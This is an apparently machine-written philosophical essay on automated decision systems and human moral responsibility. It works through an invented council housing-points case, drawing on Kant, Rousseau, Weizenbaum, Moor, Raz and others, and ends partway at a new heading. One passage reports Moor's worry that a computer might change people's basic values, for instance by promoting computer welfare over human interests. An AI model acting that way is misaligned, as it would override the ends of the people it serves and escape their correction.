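# Automated Rule Systems and Human Moral Responsibility

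## Moral agents, moral patients and the delegation of judgement

An automated rule system is software that applies stated conditions to a case and issues or proposes a result. Tax offices, benefit agencies, courts, hospitals and online communities use such systems. In several countries computers do much of the work of issuing student loans, social benefits, speeding fines and tax assessments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). When a speed camera registers a car above the limit, for example, a fine follows even if the driver was taking a sick child to hospital. A police officer might have let that driver off with a warning.

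When an automated system issues a fine, someone still has to answer for it. Writers disagree about whether software can help people decide well while people stay responsible. They differ on whether anyone can write moral judgement down as rules, how people behave once a machine does part of the work, what a human reviewer adds, and whether people bound by an automated rule can regard it as their own. They also use the words "agent", "responsible" and "autonomy" in different senses, so some of their disagreements are only apparent. An invented case helps to distinguish these senses.

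### A housing office

A town owns flats and has more applicants than flats. Its council adopts a written rule that awards points.

| Ground | Points |
|---|---|
| A doctor certifies that the present home harms the applicant's health | 40 |
| The home has too few bedrooms for the household | 10 for each missing bedroom |
| The applicant faces eviction | 30 |
| Time on the waiting list | 5 for each full year |

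An applicant who reaches 70 points receives an offer of the next suitable flat. A software company writes a program that adds up the points. A housing officer enters the facts and sends the letter the program produces.

One applicant lives in a damp flat that worsens her asthma and has one bedroom too few. She joined the list four years and one month ago. On the natural reading of the rule, she has 40 + 10 + 20 = 70 points and should get an offer. The program gives her 65. She moved house eleven months after she applied and registered the new address, and the programmer, who had to choose when waiting time starts, chose the latest registration. From that date she has waited three years and two months, so she gets 15 points for waiting instead of 20, and the officer sends her a refusal.

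### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The philosopher Kenneth Himma gives a stricter definition. He says an agent has mental states that can produce actions, and a moral agent can also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. He adds that moral agency requires consciousness. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports his definition alongside several others without settling on one. Some writers use the term more loosely. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, call some software a moral agent but do not hold it responsible.

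A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they owe it consideration for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status in nearly these terms. In a wider sense, "patient" means anything an action affects. If someone throws a brick through a window, the window is a patient in that sense, but only its owner is wronged.

An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. The housing officer could wrong the applicant by losing her file on purpose, and she could wrong him by forging a medical certificate.

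A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. If the council knowingly leaves a baby in a damp flat, it wrongs the baby, who cannot yet wrong anyone. Most people give infants the same full moral status as adults. Philosophers have found this view hard to justify without extending the same status to most animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status suggests that no existing theory fully succeeds.

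A company is arguably the opposite case, an agent but not a patient. People expect a robotics company to build in safeguards, hold it accountable when it doesn't, and make it pay damages partly in the hope that it will take more care. This treats the company as able to respond to reasons. Yet when someone defrauds it, the wrong seems to be done to its owners, staff and customers. A sceptic will say that only the directors are agents, not the company. Companies also have legal rights of their own, which might suggest that they are patients. But the encyclopedia entry distinguishes having moral status from being protected for the sake of others, and a company's legal rights may be protection of the second kind.

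A spreadsheet is neither. An officer who deletes a row from it wrongs the applicant whose row it was.

An argument that a system is not a moral agent does not settle whether it is a moral patient, since a newborn is a patient but not an agent. Even if a machine cannot deliberate about right and wrong, people may still be able to wrong it. Ladak (2023), in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, argues that all sentient AI systems should have moral standing and that there is a strong case for some non-sentient ones with preferences and goals. A being might be sentient or have preferences and goals, yet be unable to act on moral reasons. If companies are moral agents, then something can bear responsibility even if nobody can wrong it.

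Some philosophers argue that computers cannot be moral agents because they are not moral patients, but this inference needs the further premise that responsibility requires a capacity to feel. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro hold that computers cannot suffer, so nobody can punish them and it makes no sense to treat them as responsible. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies", which may act like moral agents but lack sentience. A fined company is a difficult case for the premise, since the company loses money but feels nothing, though a defender can reply that the fine works only because it hurts people inside the company.

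Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), ties moral agency closely to moral patiency. He calls beings without reason "things", which have only relative worth as means, and rational beings "persons", whom no one may use merely as means. On this view, reason both makes someone answerable to the moral law and gives her a claim on others. This makes the moral status of infants and animals hard to explain. Kant condemned cruelty to animals on the ground that it may lead people to mistreat one another, which is a reason to treat animals as if they had moral status without granting that they have it.

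### Who is responsible for the refusal?

If the applicant with 65 points and no flat asks who is responsible, she may mean several things. Philosophers have sorted these meanings in different ways. Arthur Kuflik, for example, drew up his list with computers in mind.

She may be asking what caused the refusal. Causal responsibility requires only that something made a difference to the outcome, so a storm can be causally responsible. Her move across town is one of the causes, even though she did what she should have by registering her new address.

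Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Donald Gotterbarn, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing discusses, writes of a "positive" responsibility to have regard for the effects of one's work on others. He complains that computing professionals prefer a "negative" kind that consists mainly of excuses. His example is a programmer assigned to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The programmer did so without considering that someone might be underneath. A technician set the device to table height without realising that the patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to think of this, even if the law imposed none.

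Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. Helen Nissenbaum's notion of accountability is similar. She applies it to everyone who contributed to the outcome, and to small losses of time and convenience as well as to deaths. She distinguishes it from liability, under which no one else is held responsible once someone has been found to take the blame and pay.

Most accounts of blameworthiness share at least three further conditions: the person had some control over what happened, knew or could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Sometimes these conditions should be applied to an earlier choice rather than to the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he can still be blameworthy because he chose to drink.

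Finally, legal liability is whatever consequences the law attaches to the event, and a party can be liable without being to blame. A court might order the council to give the applicant her flat without finding that anyone behaved badly.

The council chose which factors count and how much. It gave a certified illness the same weight as eight years of waiting, and it owes applicants a justification for that. It also has a duty to check how the rule works in practice and change it if necessary. How much it is to blame for the missing five points depends on what it knew. A careful drafter might have noticed the gap left by the words "each full year", but the council would be more at fault if it had received earlier complaints and done nothing.

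The programmer's choice of date made the difference between 70 and 65. She had a duty to ask what the council meant. If she asked and was told wrong, she could hardly have known better, and the blame moves to whoever told her. If she guessed, she keeps some of it. Kirsten Martin argues that a company which sells a system for use in a particular kind of decision takes on responsibility for its ethical implications there, so on this view the programmer's employer is responsible too. Whether the company is also liable depends on the law and the contract. Nissenbaum noticed in the 1990s that software licences tended to assert the maker's ownership while disclaiming accountability for how well the product worked.

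The officer who entered the right facts and sent the letter is the only person the applicant meets. He can tell her the total but can't explain how the program counted her years, so he can't properly answer for the decision, though that is hardly his fault. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who studied automation in public administration, describe a similar shift in decision-making from "street-level" officials, who once decided how a policy applied to each person, to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. The officer deserves little blame as long as nothing looks wrong. He deserves more if the applicant shows him her original registration slip, which suggests a mistake, and he tells her that the computer has decided.

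The program is only causally responsible for the refusal. The applicant is the moral patient in the strict sense, since she is the one with a complaint. Her complaint is against several people, who owe her different things.

### Written rules, learned models and language models

That trace was possible because the housing program is an explicit rule system. People wrote each condition, and a reader can find the line of code that sets the starting date. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build ethical considerations into machines, call this a top-down approach and contrast it with bottom-up approaches that learn from data.

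Suppose the council had commissioned a learned model instead. The company would have collected thousands of past housing decisions and fitted a model to predict which applicants the officers had housed. Nobody would have written "40" next to "health". The fitting would have set the weights, which would also have reflected any accidental patterns in the old decisions. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves only in snow and huskies only in towns may use snow to identify wolves, and then misclassify a wolf in a street. A housing model might use a postcode in the same way. People would still have chosen the data and what the model should predict, but it is harder to connect those choices to a particular refusal. Andreas Matthias concluded from such difficulties that the less people can control a system's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

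A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Given the applicant's letter and the council's rule, it could draft a well-written refusal. The rule would then be part of the model's input rather than a set of conditions that the computer executes. The reasons in the draft might also have little to do with how the result came about.

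Whether anyone can inspect a rule is a separate matter from how it was made. Some American judges consulted risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the scores were calculated, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret. Explicit code can also grow until no single programmer understands all of it.

James Moor's well-known scale classifies machines by the role of ethics in them. An assembly robot that puts a worker out of a job has only an ethical impact. An autopilot is an "implicit" ethical agent because its designers built it for safety. An "explicit" agent uses ethical premises to reach its results, and a "full" agent can make ethical judgements and justify them, as humans do. The housing program is arguably an explicit agent, since its code contains the premise that illness outweighs a few years' waiting, but the program only does addition. Tolmeijer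 and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. A high place on the scale is therefore weak evidence that a machine can bear responsibility.

### Delegating, deferring and taking advice

To delegate a decision is to give another person or a system the power to make it on one's behalf. If the program's letters go out without anyone making a further decision, the council has delegated the decision on each application to the program. The council keeps its own duties when it does this, as does a manager who leaves hiring to a deputy.

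Now suppose that the officer must approve each letter. Nobody has delegated the final decision to the program, but he can make that decision in two ways. He can sign whatever appears on the screen because he trusts it. This is deference, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without working out the reasons oneself. Or he can treat the total as advice, look up the registration date and make up his own mind, perhaps reaching the same result. Office records might look identical in the two cases, but we can distinguish them by asking him why he refused the application. If he deferred, the only reason he can give is that the program's total was 65.

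Deference is often sensible. The council's rule relies on doctors' judgement of whether a flat is making someone ill, and few people would want councillors to judge asthma cases themselves. But deference can also go badly wrong, even when nobody has delegated a judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crews of two other warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Nobody had given the *Vincennes* authority over their captains' judgement, but the captains did not dispute its crew's identification because they thought Aegis gave that crew information they lacked.

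### Laws that people give themselves

Even if the applicant gets her five points back, she might still ask why the points rule has any authority over her. One old answer, known as self-legislation, is that a law can bind a free person only if it is in some sense her own. The modern history of this idea begins with Rousseau.

Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force creates no right. A robber with a pistol can make me hand over my purse, but I would have no duty to give it up if I could keep it from him. People also cannot sign themselves over to a ruler, because someone who renounces all liberty takes the morality out of his own acts. Legitimate authority must therefore rest on agreement, and Rousseau looks for a form of association in which each member, "while uniting himself with all, may still obey himself alone". He proposes that everyone give himself and all his rights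 to the whole community. Because everyone gives everything, the terms are the same for all, and nobody has an interest in making them harsh. Each member shares in making the law as a citizen and obeys it as a subject. Rousseau's chapter on *The Civil State* adds that people gain a moral liberty from this, because to act on mere appetite is slavery while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". He does not pursue the point, remarking that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his concern there.

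Kant begins with the maxim, the principle on which a person acts, and asks whether that person could will it as a law for everyone. A man short of money thinks of borrowing on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in difficulties did so, no one would believe such promises, and the maxim could not work as a universal law. Kant also argues that a law imposed from outside binds a person only while that person has some interest in obeying it, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment. Moral duty, he thinks, has no such condition, so it can bind people only if they can regard their own will as the author of the law. He calls this principle the autonomy of the will and classes every rival principle as heteronomy. He also describes a realm of ends, a community of beings who each give universal law and are also subject to it, and says plainly that it is an ideal.

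If my will created my duties, it could presumably abolish them, and if I had a good reason to impose them on myself, that reason must already have bound me. Critics call this the Kantian paradox. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, reply that it rests on a very widespread misreading. On their account, Kant never clearly claims that we give ourselves the supreme moral principle. Self-legislation concerns particular moral laws, such as the one against lying, and even there Kant asks us only to act as if we were giving them. The laws come from practical reason. This reading removes the paradox, but it also weakens the sense of "author", since a person who regards herself as author of the law against lying had no say in its content.

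Kant's moral autonomy differs from the autonomy of a town that makes its own laws. It belongs to each rational will individually, and no vote can change what it requires. A town enacts its laws on a particular date, and a majority can repeal them. Another town may also decide differently, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Kant's Legacy* finds in tension with the universality that law implies. Rousseau goes so far as to say that no fundamental law can bind the people as a body, not even the social contract.

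The two are easy to confuse because Kant drew his picture of moral autonomy from politics. In *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy* (2018), Kleingeld traces it to the lectures on natural law that Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*. According to a student's transcript, he taught that a law is just if it could have arisen from the agreement of all. In *The Principle of Autonomy in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kleingeld stresses that this test did not require citizens' actual consent. She explains the later disappearance of the principle of autonomy from Kant's ethics by changes in his political philosophy.

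"The people made this rule themselves" can therefore mean that they took part in making it, or only that all of them could have agreed to it. A town meeting might pass the points rule by a large majority and still give illness so little weight that no sick person could have accepted it. An official, on the other hand, might consult nobody and still draft a rule that everyone could accept. The starting date in the housing program has not passed either test so far. The programmer picked it, and the applicant learned of it when the application was refused.

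## The view that moral judgement should not be handed over

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that people should make moral decisions themselves, even where a machine would decide just as well. The housing council could let a machine choose the rule, deciding for instance that illness earns 40 points, or it could write the rule itself and let the machine apply it to each applicant. These two jobs overlap, since the programmer who meant only to apply the words "each full year" had to choose a starting date. They still need separate treatment, because the four best-known arguments for leaving moral decisions to people count heavily against a machine that chooses the rule and much less against one that applies it.

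### Kant on letting others think

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. People bring it on themselves, he says, when they have enough understanding but lack the courage or resolution to use it. He blames laziness and cowardice for keeping so many adults immature for life and for making it easy for others to set themselves up as guardians. A person can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor to choose his diet, and he need not think as long as he can pay.

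The argument has two premises: ordinary adults can judge what they ought to do, and an adult who could judge but leaves it to someone else because that is easier or safer is at fault. The quality of the guidance makes no difference, because even a pastor who was always right would be a substitute for his parishioner's conscience, and so would a computer. The premises do not cover real ignorance, so councillors may still leave questions about asthma to doctors.

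Suppose the councillors dread telling either the sick or the long-waiting that they come second, so they let a machine set the points and adopt whatever it produces. Kant condemns this conduct. If they argue the question out and then have a computer do the sums, they have used their own understanding, and his argument gives them no reason to do the arithmetic by hand. Nor does it rule out a machine that drafts the rule, provided the councillors examine the draft and can defend it as their own. An officer who signs refusals unread because checking is tedious is at fault, even though the machine only applied the rule. The fault lies in how people use the machine, so it can occur whether the machine sets the rule or applies it. Kant's premises cannot settle whether people with such a machine would keep up the effort or skill of judging for themselves, because that is a question about behaviour.

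### Weizenbaum on alien grounds

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as the work of judges and psychiatrists, even if computers could do them. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) quotes him at length. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions, if only in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, and that some of the decisions might be correct. But he argued that computers would reach their decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

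One premise of this view is that a computer's intelligence, however the machine acquires it, remains alien to human concerns. The other is that a decision about a person's life needs grounds drawn from those concerns, so a correct result on other grounds is not good enough. The second premise is plausible, because a prisoner sentenced by coin toss could still complain even if a careful court would have passed the same sentence.

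This argument clearly applies to a machine that set the housing points unaided, because nothing in its working would reflect what it is like to be ill in a damp flat or to wait eight years for a better one. It is harder to apply to the program that adds up the points. The applicant was refused under the council's rule, which was wrongly dated but still the council's, and an officer working by hand would have used the same rule. The learned model that the council might have commissioned is a worse case. If it refused applicants because of their postcodes, it would refuse them for a reason nobody should accept, even if the old officers would have refused the same people.

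Weizenbaum's claim is stronger than this. He wrote "always and necessarily", which covers every computer in a courtroom or a clinic, so his argument works only if the premise about alien intelligence holds without exception.

### Moor's reply

The philosopher Moor thinks Weizenbaum has not shown this. Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in a culture, whose bases for deciding must be inappropriate to the context. Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the sick better than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never has an infection may still be very good at choosing treatments for one. Moor also finds the word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal operation or the reasons it could give for a decision, and Weizenbaum has not proved that either must be unacceptable.

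In his own view, how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is essentially an empirical question. In 1979 he thought that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match human beings. The kind of evidence needed depends on the kind of decision. Under what he calls clear standards, people can classify each decision as correct or incorrect, as with bets on a horse race. A bettor who regularly picks winners is competent even if he can't explain his choices. Under fuzzy standards, people often can't classify decisions this way, and the fuzzier the standards, the more the justifications matter. It may be impossible to count how many correct grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask her to justify particular grades and judge the justifications.

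Moor used MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, as his example of a computer working under fuzzy standards. It advised doctors on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, who often need treatment before anyone has identified the bacteria for certain. The program had over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or action. The doctor entered laboratory results, allergies and the state of the patient's kidneys and liver, and the program recommended a therapy. It could also show why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, so a doctor could check its competence in a particular case without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its therapy recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret, because experts disagreed about the right therapy in some cases and Moor does not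 report how often they would have accepted one another's advice.

In the housing office, adding up points has clear standards once someone has fixed the starting date, because an auditor could recalculate a thousand files and count the errors. Deciding how many points each circumstance should earn has fuzzy standards, because nobody can count correct weightings of asthma against time spent waiting. A council that wanted to know whether a machine was good at setting the points would have to judge the machine's justifications. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer would one day justify judicial decisions with a superb philosophical theory of justice.

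Moor's test works well for MYCIN because the program's explanations came from the same rules as its advice, so a doctor who checked the explanation was also checking the decision. The reasons that a language model drafts may not reflect how the decision was made. Moor holds that good performance, including good justifications, is enough to establish competence without examining how the machine works inside. A council could rely on this when it assesses a proposed set of weights, because it can judge the arguments for them on their merits. It would have less reason to infer from a few well-argued refusals that the machine had decided thousands of other cases for equally good reasons.

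Moor also holds that a computer's competence does not settle whether it should make a decision. He asks whether people should keep some decisions even if computers could make them well, and rejects three general rules that might seem to require this.

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* He replies that if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, this could outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding for oneself.
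- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that it might be right to accept somewhat worse decisions in order to spare people from it.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* He imagines computers that drive far more safely than people do, with accidents soaring whenever a human being takes over.

He does draw one limit, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples are human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. People judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further by which to judge the values themselves. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they have reason to stop a computer from changing those ends, for instance by promoting computer welfare to the detriment of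 humans.

This limit clearly allows the program to add up points. Whether it also allows a machine to set them depends on how broadly "priorities" is read. Giving a certified illness as many points as eight years of waiting means weighing the relief of suffering against fairness to people who have queued, which looks like setting a priority among basic values. Yet Moor thinks that people rarely change their basic values and that his limit leaves computers a wide range of possible decisions, which suggests he had something more general in mind than a points table. A council could perhaps rank the values itself and let a computer work out which points would best serve that ranking. But the council would then have to specify how strongly it prefers one value to the other, which is most of the work of setting the points.

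Moor is closer to Weizenbaum on one practical matter, warning that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at the task. A company spokesman might announce that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff when it had only worked out which fifth of the staff had served the shortest time. People therefore have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use the computer than a person. Moor expects economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

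### Acting for the right reasons

Moor judges a decision-maker by its record, its justifications and the consequences of using it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something can be missing even when all three are satisfactory. They discuss autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human operator, and make two objections to them. One relies on the claim that nobody can codify morality. The other is meant to hold even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as soldiers do.

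The argument's first premise is that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues take this from just war theory, which requires a state going to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. They extend the requirement to soldiers' conduct during the fighting, and cite the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support. The second premise is that machines cannot act for reasons at all. On the accounts Purves and colleagues consider, a person acts for a reason only if she takes some fact to count in favour of the act, or if it at least strikes her as important. They deny that artificial intelligence can have such attitudes.

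Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the imagined case of a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in full in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier takes no pleasure in harming people, but he does not treat the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion, kills many enemy soldiers and follows the rules about civilians and proportionate force because he likes following orders. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine. They do not conclude that such weapons are always wrong. The weapons' lack of moral reasons for acting counts against using them, but this could be outweighed if, say, they made far fewer mistakes than people.

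Real soldiers also act from hatred and revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) therefore objects that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This is persuasive where cruelty is common. It does not remove the unease about the sociopath, who is not cruel either, but it suggests that his indifference may be a lesser evil than cruelty.

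Dombrovszki objects that the argument also applies to self-driving cars, which most people welcome even though the cars may have to make choices that determine who lives. Purves and colleagues know that most people view self-driving cars and autonomous weapons differently, and can answer that the lives saved on the roads outweigh the objection to letting machines make such choices. But a defender of autonomous weapons can then hope that they will save enough lives in war to outweigh it too. The dispute then becomes the one Moor wanted, about how often each machine makes mistakes.

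The first premise has to be extended to cover housing decisions, which are rarely a matter of life and death. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) does say that the morally important decisions people will hand to machines include those about how to distribute benefits and burdens. Still, most people would be much less troubled by a housing officer who cared nothing for the applicants but processed every file correctly and courteously than by the sociopathic soldier, and many would think the officer a good official.

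The applicant may have a claim to consideration, as distinct from the officer's sympathy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties cover both what decision-makers find out and what they do with it, and using automated systems sometimes violates them. Grant and colleagues treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems in particular. A council that publishes its points rule and checks that the program follows it is more likely to meet these duties than one that relies on a model nobody can read.

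Purves and colleagues compare two kinds of landmine, which helps to separate choosing a rule from applying it. An ordinary landmine does not choose whom to kill, so it escapes this objection, though it is open to others. A sophisticated mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose, and would do so without reasons. The points program resembles the ordinary mine, because the council had reasons for deciding that everyone with 70 points gets an offer, and the program exercises no discretion. A machine that weighed applicants' circumstances case by case, or set the points, would resemble the sophisticated mine.

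The comparison also shows a drawback of the argument. The mine that can spare civilians is surely the better one to use, if anyone must use mines, and a housing program that could recognise unusual hardship might be better than one that only adds up numbers. Purves and colleagues accept that a full verdict must weigh these benefits against their objection. Their argument gives the council a reason to prefer the cruder program but doesn't settle how strong that reason is.

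### Standing behind a decision

When the housing officer tells the applicant that she has 65 points, she can hold him to account for saying so. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) build their argument in *The Testimony Gap* on this feature of speech. They take it from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts a claim commits to defending it with reasons and acting in keeping with it. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not grasped what the words mean.

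If asserting is an act that one answers for, then only a being that can answer for its acts can assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady add the widely held premise that machines cannot bear moral responsibility, and conclude that a machine cannot testify, give evidence or state a claim, even if its output looks like one. They compare its outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to produce "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading, but the parrot has not told her so. A machine's output can serve as a justification only if a person vouches for it.

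Writers on automation often speak of a responsibility gap, where someone seems to be needed to take responsibility for a harm but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. Sparrow and Flenady call the corresponding problem with claims a testimony gap. Someone who vouches for a machine and is then challenged can reply that "the machine said so", but this is only an excuse and does not justify the claim. The officer gives the applicant the same reply when he tells her that the computer has decided. It is also unfair to make an officer vouch for a total he cannot check.

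The argument covers advice as well as delegated decisions. Sparrow and Flenady note that having soldiers routinely work through a machine's list of people to kill would be no better than letting the machine do the killing. By the same reasoning, an officer's signature does not improve matters if the officer signs every refusal the program proposes.

Sparrow and Flenady think people can still use machines. In their view, a person may vouch for a machine if the wider community accepts that she is suitably qualified and placed to do so. This normally requires some way of telling whether the machine is working properly, but not a full understanding of how it works. It can be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. The community can later withdraw its acceptance. Reliability may not be the only issue, however. If police use a program's predictions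 to justify arrests in a neighbourhood they have long over-policed, they have to justify the arrests as well as show that the predictions are accurate.

A manager could vouch for the program that applies the rule if she had recalculated a sample of housing files by hand, including some from applicants who had moved, but no one had done this when the refusal went out. Vouching for a machine that chooses the rule is different. The parrot earns trust because an observer can see whether the thing is red, but no one can check in this way whether illness deserves 40 points. Anyone who vouches for that claim must give reasons for it, and a person who can give those reasons has made the judgement herself. So, on this argument, a machine may propose the rule but may not, in any full sense, choose it.

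Critics can dispute the account of assertion. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have defended in a book the view that the outputs of artificial intelligence do have meaningful content. It also seems too strong to say that a machine's output is in itself no reason to believe anything, since someone who has watched the parrot get it right for a month has a good reason to believe it today. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that she believes it on her own responsibility and cannot blame the parrot if she is wrong. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, and most of what the account implies for the housing office still holds, because the applicant needs someone who can defend the total.

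She also needs someone who can understand her side. Sparrow and Flenady argue in related work that machines cannot recognise people or evaluate their claims. If she argues that moving house should not set her wait back by a year, the program can at most process a new entry. Only a person can see that she may be right and feel obliged to answer her.

### What people lose when they stop deciding

All four arguments find some fault in the decision or in the way people came to rely on it. In *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, Lenman (2001) is concerned instead with the people left with nothing to do. He argues that machines which provide what people used to provide for themselves may sometimes be of doubtful benefit, because the value of many goods depends on how they are produced and on what people contribute to producing them. For example, a guest may value a home-cooked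 meal partly because a friend took the trouble to cook it, and would lose something if a machine made an identical one.

The point does not extend to every activity. Teaching notes from the University of Warwick that discuss Lenman list waste disposal, home cleaning and personal hygiene as tasks where replacing people with machines might be a further benefit to the person served. People sometimes need help with these tasks but would rather not have another person around. Parts of a housing application are similar, since someone who faces eviction or has an embarrassing illness may prefer a form to an interview.

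Adding up points is drudgery, and the officer probably loses little when a computer does it. Deciding who most needs a home is more plausibly the kind of activity Lenman has in mind. When residents argue over whether the sick should come before those who have waited longest, they may come to understand one another's circumstances, and the resulting rule expresses the concern they showed by taking part. A machine could produce the same table of points without any of this. How much the town would lose depends on whether its debates actually work this way, and an applicant with asthma might reasonably give up much public discussion for an earlier and more accurate answer.

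## The view that rule systems are instruments and people remain responsible

The housing council could reply to these worries that people still make the decisions, that the program is a means of carrying them out, and that those people are responsible for every letter it produces. On this instrument view, people can hand over a great deal of work as long as they remain responsible for the results. Its defenders have to explain how an officer can be responsible for acting on a total he did not work out. Political philosophers had already met this problem when considering commands given by people.

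### Following a command and answering for it

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Wolff (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. To obey is to do what someone says because he says it. An armed thief, like Rousseau's robber, has power but no right to command. A good argument has no authority in this sense either, since the person it persuades acts because of the argument and not because someone told him to.

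Wolff thinks the state's claim to authority conflicts with responsibility. People can reason about their choices, so they have a continuing obligation to find out what they ought to do, which means gathering facts, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. A responsible person may learn about her duties from others only by following their reasoning, as one mathematician follows another's proof, and not by taking their word, as people do with an explorer's reports of distant places. Wolff borrows Kant's term and calls such a person autonomous, because she gives laws to herself. She may do what the captain of a sinking ship orders, since confusion would cause deaths, but strictly speaking she never obeys him or anyone else, and she would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and the others were following him. Wolff concludes that an autonomous person cannot accept any state's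 claim that citizens ought to follow its laws because they are its laws.

Wolff distinguishes giving up autonomy from giving up responsibility. Someone who follows orders without asking whether they are good has given up his autonomy, but he remains responsible for what he does. An officer who signs whatever the program produces is in this position. Wolff also admits that giving up autonomy can be reasonable, as when a patient puts herself in her doctor's hands, and he even wonders whether keeping it is ever reasonable in a world full of technical expertise. This admission is awkward given his view that autonomy is our primary obligation.

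In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. It normally has authority over someone if she would comply better with her own reasons by treating its directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directives should rest on reasons that already apply to her, and the matter should be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for herself. For example, a patient already has reason to get well, and if her doctor knows more about her illness than she does, she is more likely to recover by taking the prescription than by guessing.

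The housing officer also has reasons to apply the council's rule accurately and treat similar applicants alike. Over thousands of files, a computer makes fewer addition errors than a tired officer, so he will usually comply better with those reasons if he accepts its total. He will do worse if he accepts it for applicants who have moved house, because of the program's starting date. Raz's test therefore supports relying on the program for some files, but not an instruction to follow it in every case. The test gives even less support to a machine that sets the points. Residents disagree about what they owe to the sick and to those who have waited, so it is hard to show that a machine would help them meet those obligations better, and they may reasonably think they should decide the matter themselves.

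Strictly, the program is not an authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes an authority, in Raz's sense, as a subject who issues directives and claims legitimate authority in doing so. The program makes no such claim. When the officer treats its total as binding, he is following the council, which told him to use the program, so it is the council that has to pass the test.

The people subject to an authority must also be able to know that it passes the test, and Placani (2021) doubts that they can. The officer cannot know this without help, because he cannot see how the program counts years.

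Other critics doubt that passing the test is enough. I may invest my savings better by following an adviser's instructions, but the philosopher Stephen Darwall denies that this alone could give her the standing to make demands of me. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions. Seth Lazar makes a related point about automated decisions in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He argues that justifying a decision does not settle how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly objects that treating a well-aligned system as legitimate for that reason alone "mistakes performance for authorization".

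Even if the programmer's starting date turned out to be the better rule, perhaps because it helped the council keep its records straight, she would still have had no authority to choose it. Raz explains well why an officer may rely on a calculation, but his critics are right that a good result doesn't settle who may make the rule.

### Deferring while keeping oversight

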